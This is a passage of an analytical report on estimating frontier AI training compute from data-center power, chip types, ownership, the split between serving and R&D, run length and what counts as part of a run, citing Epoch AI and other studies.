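For most sites, Epoch AI does not know the chip type and infers it from who owns the chips and when the site opened. It estimates which chips each company has bought over time and assumes that the chips start working one quarter after the sale. The database therefore lists Nvidia B200s for a Microsoft data center that opened in the second quarter of 2025, and a mix of two TPU generations for a Google data center that opened in early 2026.

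The ownership records are estimates too. Epoch AI divides Nvidia's sales among the biggest buyers using analysts' reports, the companies' capital spending and Nvidia's statements about how much of its revenue they provide. It gives Amazon and Google the same share for 2025, about 9% each, but says the true split may differ. The records for xAI come from Epoch AI's own study of xAI's data centers, so using them to infer what is in those data centers would be circular, and Epoch AI excludes them for that purpose. Even a perfect record would cover a whole company rather than a single building, and a company like Microsoft could put its new chips in one state and leave older ones in another.

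The size of the error from guessing the wrong chip depends on the chip generations involved. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists the H100 at 700 watts and its successor, the B200, at 1,000. The B200 is about 2.5 times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic. If overheads are the same for both, an analyst who assumed B200s at a site full of H100s would overestimate its speed by a factor of about 1.75. An analyst could have made this kind of mistake in 2025, when some customers delayed or cancelled GB200 orders because racks were overheating.

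The step from Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, to Rubin is larger. Nvidia's specifications for a 100 MW "AI factory" include 40,000 Rubin chips with a combined 8-bit speed of 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s, 3.4 times that of the GB300 site above. Nvidia's chip count looks high, however. Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 specs breakdown* says a rack draws about 190 or 230 kilowatts, depending on its power setting. Even at 190 kilowatts, the racks for 40,000 chips would need 106 MW on their own. With Epoch AI's IT overhead included, 100 MW would support roughly 27,000 to 33,000 Rubin chips, with 2.3 to 2.8 times the speed of the GB300 site. Each Rubin chip is 3.5 times as fast as a GB300 in 8-bit but only 1.6 times as fast in 16-bit.

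The number of H100e per gigawatt also drifts over time for a company's whole fleet. OpenAI has disclosed that its computing power grew from about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* converts these figures into 103,000 and 1.7 million H100e. Applying the 2023 ratio to the 2025 power figure would give slightly under a million.

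### Equal power at Horinger and Abilene

Huawei's site at Horinger is a harder case because both the power and the chips are estimates. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applies the cooling model to four buildings and gets up to 286 MW. It excludes similar buildings to the north that have too little cooling for powerful AI chips. Epoch AI then multiplies the 286 MW by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the surrounding development zone, to get 216 MW. Three of the four buildings were operating by November 2026, with 170 MW.

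The 76% is an average for the whole zone, and Huawei's buildings could be fuller or emptier. If every rack were full, the three buildings would have about 107,000 H100e instead of 81,000.

Cottier and Bye choose the chips by matching the buildings' opening dates with Huawei's estimated sales, with a lag of four months. They estimate about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. They check the 910C figure against the 907,000 that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. Horinger would have taken 11% of them, which is plausible, but 6% or 20% would be plausible too.

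Dividing IT power by computing capacity gives the power each site needs to match the speed of one H100. The table uses Epoch AI's late-November figures for the American sites.

| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | Capacity (thousand H100e) | Kilowatts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019 | 0.81 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769 | 0.83 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475 | 0.84 |
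| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770 | 0.88 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818 | 1.27 |
| Horinger, operating | Huawei | 170 | 81 | 2.1 |
| Horinger, Building 6 (planned for 2028) | Huawei | 135 | 37 | 3.6 |

At Abilene's ratio of computing capacity to power, Horinger's 170 MW would support about 210,000 H100e, 2.6 times its estimated capacity. An observer who knew only the two sites' power would miss this difference. Differences also occur within the United States. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which uses the company's own Trainium chips, has a quarter more IT power than Abilene but a fifth less computing capacity.

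Building 6 is the oddest row because its newer chips are expected to do less with each watt, whereas newer chips usually do more. Epoch AI expects it to use the Ascend 950DT, which has roughly half the 8-bit speed of an H100, while the older 910C has about three quarters. In a study of Huawei's plans, Epoch AI attributes the lower speed to manufacturing. The 910C has two large pieces of silicon, many of which reportedly came from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The 950 relies more on China's SMIC, and Huawei probably made its pieces smaller so that fewer would have defects. An analyst who assumed that Building 6 would match the existing buildings would estimate about 64,000 H100e, 1.7 times Epoch AI's figure.

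### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

An H100-equivalent measures only peak arithmetic speed. Epoch AI warns that it leaves out memory, the connections between chips, the type of workload and the software, all of which affect the speed a user gets.

Memory speed matters because a chip has to fetch numbers before it can multiply them. Huawei sells two versions of the 950 with the same computing silicon and therefore the same H100e. One can read 1.6 terabytes a second from its memory, and the other can read 4. When a model generates text, the chips read its stored numbers over and over, so the second version could be more than twice as fast at generating text.

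Horinger also looks less far behind when measured by memory speed. Blablová and Rahman list 3.2 terabytes a second for the 910C, 3.3 for the H100, and 8 for the B200 and B300. With 50,000 Nvidia chips in each of its eight buildings, Abilene has about 1.9 times as much memory speed per megawatt as Horinger, compared with 2.6 times as much arithmetic.

Developers split large models across many chips, which must constantly exchange results. Each B200 can exchange 1,800 gigabytes a second with its neighbors and each 910C only 540, according to Blablová and Rahman. However, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* describes a Huawei system that directly connects 384 910Cs, whereas Nvidia's rack connects 72 chips. Huawei's system totals about 290 H100e and Nvidia's about 180. Whether the number of connected chips or the speed of their links matters more depends on the model, and a total in H100e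 reflects neither.

These omissions make the peak speed a poorer guide to useful work, especially when comparing different makers' chips, though they are not errors in the peak speed itself. Some of them also affect the estimate of utilization.

### The size of the error

If the site uses a known type of Nvidia chip, an error factor of about 1.2 at 90% probability is reasonable for this step, before counting the error in the site's power. Estimates of power per GB300 differ by about 15%, from 2.12 to 2.44 kilowatts. Sources also disagree slightly about the chip's 8-bit speed. Lockwood lists 4.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the B300, a tenth below SemiAnalysis's figure for the GB300. Other makers' chips need a wider margin, perhaps 1.3, because Epoch AI bases their overheads on an Nvidia rack. If the company has also disclosed the number of chips, the calculation doesn't need power, and only the disagreement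 about speed remains.

Horinger is a starting point for estimating the error when the chip type is a guess. Cottier and Bye give it a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, or about a factor of two either way from the middle on a logarithmic scale. That range includes an error of about a factor of 1.5 in the power estimate. Independent errors combine through the squares of their logarithms, so removing the power error leaves a factor of about 1.7 for the chips.

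But chip type adds little uncertainty at Horinger, because Huawei almost certainly used its own chips there, and the 910B and 910C differ by only about 14% in speed per watt. In the United States the same building could hold Nvidia, Google or Amazon chips, and confusing Blackwell with Rubin would put the estimate off by a factor of 2.3 or more. An error factor of 2 at 90% is therefore a safer general figure. It may still be too narrow for a site that opens in early 2027, while companies are switching to Rubin. The likely values for such a site form two clusters with little between them, so a separate estimate for each chip generation would be better than a single range.

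## Who uses the chips and how much goes to training

The company that owns a data center's chips often rents them to someone else, so an analyst cannot assume that the owner is the one using them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the computing capacity they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes xAI, before SpaceX acquired it, as the only major company working purely on AI development that owned most of the chips it used.

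### Owners, tenants and users

Even xAI's own site is now partly rented to other companies. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that this left SpaceXAI, the AI lab inside SpaceX, with about 1.1 million of SpaceX's 1.4 million H100e. Google then rented another 110,000 chips from October. Overhead images of Colossus 1 would not show whether SpaceXAI or Anthropic was using it.

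Developers also spread their work over many sites. Amazon's campus in Indiana had an estimated 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and many news reports describe it as built for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that this was about 40% of the capacity Anthropic was using. A campus in Mississippi with about 200,000 H100e probably serves Anthropic too, but the evidence is weaker. The rest was mostly in Amazon's and Google's other data centers, where outsiders can't tell Anthropic's chips from those of other customers.

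Companies can quickly reassign chips from one job to another. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic's stock-market prospectus describes software for distributing work among Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips at several cloud companies.

Cloud companies also use chips to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and it is debatable whose capacity these chips should count toward. Anthropic pays for them, so Epoch AI counts them as Anthropic's. OpenAI does not pay for the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers, and Epoch AI leaves them out, although they might increase OpenAI's total by up to 25%. OpenAI probably could not move them to a training run.

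### From a developer's megawatts to its chips

OpenAI's disclosure of 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 covers all the data centers it uses, so they don't have to be found individually. To convert the power into chips, Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix as Nvidia's sales, after a delay for installation. Suppose OpenAI added 100 MW in a year when Nvidia sold a million H100s needing 1,500 watts each and a million older A100s needing 1,000 watts each. The H100s would need 60% of the total power for those chips, so Epoch AI would assign them 60 MW of OpenAI's addition, enough for 40,000 H100s. The other 40 MW would support 40,000 A100s.

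Epoch AI combines the uncertainties with a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each input from a range the researchers consider plausible, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The middle 90% of the results form the published range. For OpenAI, the inputs include:

- a 10% chance that the 1.9 GW refers to whole facilities, in which case the simulation divides it by a PUE of 1.1 to 1.7
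- rounding of up to 50 MW in either direction
- an installation delay of half a quarter to two quarters, which affects how many of the chips are newer models
- an IT overhead between 1.00 and 1.35.

The simulation gives 1.74 million H100e. A separate calculation, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion and typical rental prices, gives 1.64 million. For the end of 2024, the spending method gave a figure almost a third higher than the power method, so the close match a year later may be partly luck.

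The table shows Epoch AI's estimates for five developers at the end of 2025. The error factors are calculated from the width of each 90% range.

| Developer | Capacity used (million H100e) | 90% range | Error factor | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 1.3 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 1.6 | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
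| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 1.4 | A competitor's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 1.6 | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | 1.2 | Company statements about Colossus |

SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because it was using all of Colossus at the time. DeepMind's share of Google's computing is harder to estimate. Google said that about half of its AI computing went to its cloud business in 2025, but that half includes outside customers and businesses using DeepMind's Gemini models. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounted for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall. At Meta, the AI lab shares chips with the systems that recommend posts and advertisements. Epoch AI puts the lab's share at 33% to 80%, a range it calls "vibe-sy".

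The figure for Anthropic comes from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW, roughly three quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Both figures could be right if much of Anthropic's capacity arrived late in the year or its chips were cheaper. But OpenAI had a motive to shape what investors thought of a competitor.

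### How much of the world's capacity the leading developers use

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025, and that the five developers together probably used less than half. The medians in the table, which Epoch AI published later, add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million that would have been working if chips took one quarter to install. If installation took two quarters, the world total would have been about 12 million and the five developers' share closer to half, although a longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta.

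Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers, running open models, and other kinds of AI such as recommendation systems and video generators. An analyst who knows only that a building is full of AI chips therefore has no strong reason to think a leading developer uses it. This may be changing, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding capacity faster than the rest of the world. If the two kept growing a third faster than the world total each year, their combined share would double in two and a half years.

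### Serving, experiments and final runs

A developer divides its computing capacity between serving users and research and development (R&D). R&D includes the final training run for a released model, but also small experiments, the generation of artificial training data, and runs that fail or produce models the company never releases. Meta, for example, trained Llama 4 Behemoth on 32,000 H100s and never released it. Meta had by then built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for training its most advanced models, so an observer who assumed that the largest run used the whole cluster would have overestimated the number of chips in that run by a factor of about three.

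The best-known breakdown covers OpenAI in 2024. According to press reports of investor documents, its spending was $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving users, and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumes two years, so it counts $2 billion for research and $5 billion for total R&D. It estimates that final training runs cost about $500 million, or 9.6% of R&D. Because models come out some time after they are trained, this estimate covers models that OpenAI released or announced between roughly April 2024 and March 2025.

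Both sides of that division are uncertain. If OpenAI had spread its research costs over three years instead of two, R&D would have been $6 billion and the share 8%. The documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last part of the year are projections. For the final runs, Epoch AI had to guess the compute of most models, and its estimate for the video generator Sora Turbo ranges from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP.

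Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared these figures with the estimated cost of the companies' final runs:

- MiniMax spent $141 million from October 2024 to September 2025. Final runs for the models it released in 2025 account for 22.6% of that.
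- Z.ai spent $216 million from July 2024 to June 2025. Final runs for the models it released from October 2024 to September 2025 account for 12.3%.

Denain and Wu estimate a model's training cost by dividing its training FLOP by the speed a chip achieves and multiplying the resulting hours by a rental price. They assume prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and a utilization of 0.15 to 0.35 for pretraining, and run 50,000 simulations. For some models, they also have to guess the training compute. One is MiniMax's video generator Hailuo 02, which makes up about 40% of the company's final-run total and has an estimated cost of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share of MiniMax's R&D total that went to final runs falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. This is a lower bound, because the R&D total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on developing Hailuo.

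The spending totals also have problems. Z.ai's figure covers only computing services it bought from others, and adding its own hardware would lower its share. For MiniMax, another Epoch AI breakdown gives $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, slightly more than Denain and Wu give for a full year that includes those months. If the $142 million does cover only nine months, MiniMax's 22.6% share is too high.

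The formula for training compute uses a share of chip-time. These studies measure spending, which is roughly proportional to it. An analyst who uses the Chinese shares should also use Denain and Wu's assumptions about utilization. If the true utilization was half what they assumed, the final runs took twice as much chip-time, so the true share is twice as high. Combining their share with a much higher utilization from another source would overestimate the training compute.

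### Whether the share is a constant

The next table combines these results with what is known about serving. The percentages are shares of compute spending, and the last column is the product of the two before it. The split between serving and R&D covers only the first nine months of 2025 for MiniMax and the first six for Z.ai.

| Developer and period | Serving users | R&D | Final runs as share of R&D | Final runs as share of all compute |
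|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 26% | 74% | 9.6% | 7% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half | unknown | unknown |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 40% | 60% | unknown | unknown |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | under a third | most | unknown | unknown |
| MiniMax, 2024–25 | 21% | 79% | 22.6% | 18% |
| Z.ai, 2024–25 | 5% | 95% | 12.3% | 12% |

Final training runs took less than half of R&D spending at all three companies for which estimates exist, even though OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much as either of the others. This finding looks reliable, but the exact share varies by a factor of more than two, and nobody has published estimates for a second year at any of the companies.

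The share that goes to final training runs could plausibly vary because a company at the frontier has to find out which ideas work, while a follower can copy them and put more of its budget into final runs. MiniMax fits this explanation, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai is also a follower, but its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu rightly decline to draw a conclusion from three companies.

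The split between serving and R&D is also unstable. OpenAI's serving share roughly doubled in a year. If final training runs stayed at 9.6% of its R&D compute, they fell from 7% to about 5% of its total compute. An analyst still using the 2024 figure of 7% would overestimate the compute for final runs by almost half.

Anthropic, by contrast, seems to have spent a smaller share of its compute budget on serving customers as its revenue grew. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, according to figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Yet Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of its compute spending went to serving customers, compared with about 40% in 2025. Part of the drop may come from accounting, since the 2025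 figure relies on press reports of company projections. Still, rapid customer growth evidently does not have to reduce the share of compute that goes to research.

Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from serving, because much of the computation goes to generating many attempts at each task so that the developer can reward the good ones. It also uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. Denain and Wu give a utilization range of 0.05 to 0.20 for this stage in their main text and 0.01 to 0.10 in their appendix. At the midpoints of these ranges, a FLOP of reinforcement learning needs between two and seven times as much chip-time as a FLOP of pretraining. As this stage grows, final runs can take up a larger share of a developer's chips without a matching increase in training compute.

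Developers are also using their own models more. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. This use is R&D, but it uses the chips for inference, just as serving customers does.

### A range for an unknown developer

The annual shares in the table can't go straight into the formula, which multiplies the share of chips by the length of the run. A run that occupies 30% of a developer's chips for three months uses 7.5% of a year's chip-time. Multiplying 7.5% by three months would count the length twice and give a quarter of the right answer.

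Only rough figures exist for the share of a developer's chips that a training run uses. Epoch AI assumes that GPT-4.5 used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s in mid-2024. OpenAI probably had around 200,000 H100e then, if its capacity grew steadily that year, so it would have used a fifth to a half of its capacity for the run. Meta's Behemoth used 32,000 chips, about 13% of the 248,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates Meta's AI researchers had at the end of 2024.

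When a developer's total capacity is known but how it divides that capacity is not, a reasonable guess is that its largest training run uses 20% of its chips, with a 90% chance that the true share is within a factor of 3 of that, or about 7% to 60%. This estimate is a judgment based on a handful of cases, most of them from 2024, and a developer that now serves far more users could easily be near the bottom of that range.

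The training share is even harder to estimate for a single building, because it may be zero. The analyst should first estimate the probability that the site is contributing to a large training run, and then estimate the share if it is. That share could be anywhere from a third, as at Meta's cluster, to all of it. An error factor can't cover both zero and nonzero shares, because multiplying or dividing a nonzero estimate by it never gives zero.

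By comparison, the error factor is about 1.5 for a site's IT power and about 2 for converting that power into computing speed when the chips are unknown. Those estimates concern physical equipment, but the share of computing given to training is a business decision that leaves little trace outside the building and can change from month to month.

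## When a training run starts, how long it lasts and what counts as part of it

The formula for training compute also includes the length of the run in seconds. To estimate it, an analyst has to work out how many days the chips ran and decide which computation counts as part of the run. Even with the company's own logs, the analyst would still have to make that decision. A developer may build a model from an older one, train it at several sites and then spend months on reinforcement learning (RL), so analysts could get different totals from the same logs depending on what they include.

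### How long runs last

Epoch AI estimates that training times for leading language models have grown by about 1.4x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3x to 1.5x. It fitted the trend to 38 models that were among the five largest by compute at release. It calculates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense.

The reason is that a developer with a fixed deadline gains training days by starting earlier, but has to use older chips and methods. Suppose chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g. A run of length L that ends on the deadline then achieves an amount proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is largest when L is 1/g. Epoch AI's median rates are 3x a year for training methods and 1.35x for chip performance per dollar, and they reproduce its central estimate:

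> Longest useful run = 1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.72 years, or 8.6 months

Given the uncertainty in both rates, the limit is between 6.1 and 14.2 months. Leading runs would reach it around May 2027 if the trend continued. Extending the trend backward from that date implies a training run of about seven months for a model released in September 2026.

An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, used a one-year limit. It also mentioned a scenario with rising budgets in which runs should not exceed six months. Epoch AI now gives that scenario less weight because a developer can add newly bought chips mid-run.

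*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* compares the theory with past training runs. The lengths of those runs were consistent with all of the theory's upper limits except the shortest, but the data did not support its account of how developers choose a length. Nine months is therefore a reasonable rough ceiling, but the formula is weak evidence about the length of any particular run. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, still lists longer training as one of three causes of the 5x annual growth in training compute, but it gives no newer growth rate for duration.

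### Clues to the dates

An outsider can sometimes date a training run to the period between a data center's opening and a model's release. *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, reports that an OpenAI research vice president said the company used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate data center in Texas to pretrain GPT-6 Astra.

If he meant Abilene, where each building has room for about 50,000 chips, the run needed at least two buildings. Epoch AI counts the second as operating from December 24, 2025, and OpenAI announced the model on September 3, 2026. That leaves 253 days for pretraining, later training and testing. If the second building was already working when Crusoe called it "live" on September 30, 2025, the window is 338 days. It could be longer still, because OpenAI could have started in one building and added the other later.

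A release date shows only the latest time at which training could have ended. In its spending studies, Epoch AI assumes a gap of one quarter between spending and release, but a company can hold back a finished model for much longer.

Training cannot have ended before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date of the newest material in its training text. But the developer may have started training before it collected the last of that text, or long afterward. It can also update an old model with recent text, in which case the cutoff is little help in dating the original run.

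Leaks and staff statements can be much more precise. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data that put GPT-4's training at about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. If the leak is accurate, the uncertainty about duration is about 11%. Elapsed time can still overstate training time if the chips stopped along the way. Yicai reported in an August 2026 headline that OpenAI had suspended training of frontier models for two weeks. A pause of that length in a run of 100 calendar days would reduce the training time by 14%.

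For a leading model released in 2026 with no such disclosure, five months of pretraining is a reasonable subjective estimate, with a 90% chance that the true length is within a factor of 2 (two and a half to ten months). That range includes both GPT-4's three months and the seven months that Epoch AI's trend implies.

### Recognizing training from power use

A detailed record of a site's power use could show when training started and stopped. During pretraining, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, pause to exchange results, and start again about once a second. In an example from *EasyRider* (2026), a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 MW while calculating and 7 MW while communicating. Serving users normally doesn't produce this steady rhythm, because requests start and finish at different times.

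*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector for this rhythm. It divides five minutes of meter readings into overlapping 16-second stretches, measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency, and looks for a peak that it can follow from one stretch to the next. The peak can move because all the chips wait for the slowest one, so the rhythm shifts when a chip overheats or a network link becomes congested. In simulations, the detector recognized at least 96% of training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency recognized 98% when the rhythm was steady, but only 23% when it drifted by around 0.4 cycles a second.

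The detector needs just two readings a second. In the simulations, operators could weaken the signal, but the most effective methods made training much more expensive.

These results come from a model of a data center in which one job uses 90% of the power for AI work. The signal would be weaker at a site where training has a smaller share. The method also detects a regular schedule rather than training itself, and Kimpson and colleagues warn that processing large batches of requests could look similar. It could also easily miss much of an RL run, because much of RL resembles serving users.

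Such rhythms can be visible in grid measurements. Cheerla (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, describes a year of records from the Virginia utility Dominion that contained a power cycle repeating about every 2.5 seconds. Analysts first mistook it for a grid stability problem, but it came from the data centers' workload. That alone does not identify a particular training run. A meter where a site joins the grid may not show why power changed, since a drop in computing and a switch to backup power can look identical.

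Power swings from training may also become harder to detect for reasons unrelated to secrecy. The American utility Southern Company limits a site's power swings to 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles a second, and the job in the *EasyRider* example would probably exceed that limit. *EasyRider* proposes equipment for each rack that turns an 80% drop in power into a gradual change over tens of seconds. If developers install such equipment widely, grid records will become less useful for dating runs.

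A sensor closer to the chip avoids this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. Their software used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen before. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart had expected classification from power use to be difficult. The newer results are more encouraging for inspectors who can install their own meters, but they don't help someone working from satellite images.

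Network traffic could also provide evidence. Baker and colleagues describe devices that would intercept data passing between chips and check it against the work an operator had declared. These devices require access to the site, and checking that a cluster ran only the declared work is still an open research problem.

### Runs spread over several sites

Developers trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 across multiple clusters, according to Epoch AI. For such a run, an analyst has to add up the chip-time at each site, and the sites may not start together. Suppose one site supplies 60,000 chips for 100 days and another supplies 40,000 of the same chips for the last 50 days. The total is 8 million chip-days. An analyst who knew only about the first site would count 6 million, and one who assumed both sites ran from the start would count 10 million.

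When one job runs at several sites in step, their power use should also rise and fall together. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, measure this with an index of how much of the variation at several substations follows a single common pattern. For N substations with equal variation and the same correlation ρ between each pair, the index is:

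> (1 + (N − 1) × ρ) ÷ N

The index would be 0.33 for three unrelated sites and 0.8 for three sites with a correlation of 0.7. The method distinguished synchronized periods from normal ones on a simulated grid with three data centers.

Its assumptions about the signal are questionable, however. Chaudhary and colleagues describe communication between chips as a spike in power that typically lasts 10–30 seconds, whereas Kimpson and colleagues and *EasyRider* describe a drop. Testing the method properly would require measurements from a real run across several sites. RL could also be spread across sites without matching power swings, since the sites generating attempts do not all have to pause at once. These sites also need to exchange far less data than sites that pretrain a model together.

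### What belongs to the run

Epoch AI counts only the final training run, not the experiments that prepared for it. That rule alone doesn't determine how to count older or borrowed work that is part of the final model.

Some developers start from another company's model. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush explains that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, started from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese developer Moonshot. Cursor continued the pretraining with more code and then added large-scale reinforcement learning. Leaving Moonshot's work out of Composer 2's compute total would omit the processing of most of its training data, while including it would count computation that Cursor's chips never performed.

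A developer can also make several models from one pretraining run. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. When comparing these models' abilities, it makes sense to include the shared pretraining in each model's training compute. But adding the totals for GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-5 to estimate OpenAI's total computation would count that pretraining four times.

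Training text written by other models raises a similar problem. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated its data. The same question applies to distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). If the other model belongs to a competitor, it was trained in the competitor's data centers, so inspecting the distiller's sites would not reveal that compute.

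Estimates of RL compute also depend on what the analyst counts. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides this compute into generating attempts, scoring the results and updating the model, and recommends that papers report each part as well as the total. Counting only the updates could give a figure that is far too low. Cursor also uses earlier versions of Composer to set up the environments where newer versions train, and an analyst could count that work as either training or research.

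A total that includes training inherited from earlier models is usually more informative about what a model can do, because that training still contributes to its abilities. Only new computation should count when judging what a particular data center has done.

### GPT-5 with different boundaries

Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of GPT-5's training compute included pretraining and the final RL, which was assumed to add between 10% and 200% of the pretraining compute. The median estimate for the total was 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the total was probably under 10^26 FLOP.

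The table shows how much the compute total depends on what counts as part of the training run. It assumes 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining. Adding 45% for RL, the middle of Epoch AI's range on a logarithmic scale, gives about the same median. The first two rows apply if SemiAnalysis is right about the shared base model. To illustrate the size of the effect, the last row adds a hypothetical larger model that used 2 × 10^26 FLOP and supplied training data.

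| What counts toward GPT-5 (10^25 FLOP) | RL adds 10% | RL adds 45% | RL adds 200% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final RL only | 0.4 | 1.6 | 7.0 |
| Final RL and a quarter of the shared pretraining | 1.2 | 2.5 | 7.9 |
| Pretraining only | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Pretraining and final RL | 3.9 | 5.1 | 10.5 |
| Pretraining, final RL and the larger model | 23.9 | 25.1 | 30.5 |

With RL at 45%, the answer in the fourth row is three times the answer in the first. If only pretraining and final RL count as part of the run, the uncertainty about RL alone gives an error factor of about 1.7 around the middle of the range.

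The choice also affects which data centers an analyst should examine. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025. If the two share a base model, OpenAI had finished most of GPT-5's pretraining before many of its 2025 data centers existed. Assigning the full 5 × 10^25 FLOP to those sites would then overestimate the training they did for GPT-5 by about a factor of three.

Whether GPT-5 took more compute than GPT-4.5 depends on whether experiments count as part of training. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's final run very likely used less, but that GPT-5 probably took more to develop once experiments are included. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute nearly doubled in 2025, to a projected $9 billion.

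### The share of reinforcement learning in 2026 models

Until about September 2024, most language models used roughly 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training, according to Epoch AI. Developers then expanded RL quickly, and Epoch AI cites one estimate that RL compute grew tenfold every four months. At that rate, RL would go from 10% to 200% of pretraining compute in just over five months, so misdating a model's training by that much could account for the whole range in the GPT-5 estimate. Epoch AI did not expect growth this fast to last much more than a year.

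Cursor has disclosed one of the few figures for a 2026 model. It says 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5 went into additional training and RL on top of an open base model, so the total is almost seven times the base model's compute. The share for RL alone could be lower, because the 85% may include continued pretraining, which Composer 2 also used. Composer 2.5 is also a specialized coding model built on another developer's base, so it is a poor guide to what OpenAI or Google does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits both pretraining and RL for the model's abilities but does not give the compute used for each.

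Research on the best way to divide a training budget between pretraining and RL does not settle how a company actually divides it either. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) suggests that RL should receive a larger share as the total budget grows. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best split gives pretraining the largest share, and RL's share first rises with the budget and then falls. Both results depend on simplified models or extrapolation, and a company may have practical reasons to choose a different split.

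For a 2026 model whose developer has disclosed nothing, total training compute could plausibly be 1.1 to 7 times the pretraining compute, or a factor of 2.5 either way from the middle. Each FLOP of RL takes two to seven times as much chip-time as a FLOP of pretraining, so RL that adds 45% to the pretraining FLOP occupies the chips for 0.9 to 3 times as long as pretraining. An analyst who saw a cluster busy with one model for eight months and treated all that time as pretraining could therefore considerably overestimate the model's training compute.

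## How much of the chips' peak speed a training run achieves

The last term needed for training compute is utilization, the fraction of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful computation. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as the typical range for large training runs spread over many chips. Two recent technical reports, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (June 2026) and Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), describe pretraining at only about 20%. Utilization figures are hard to compare because developers differ in which operations and hours they count and which peak speed they divide by.

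### Two ways to count operations

Model FLOP utilization (MFU) counts only the operations that the model's design requires:

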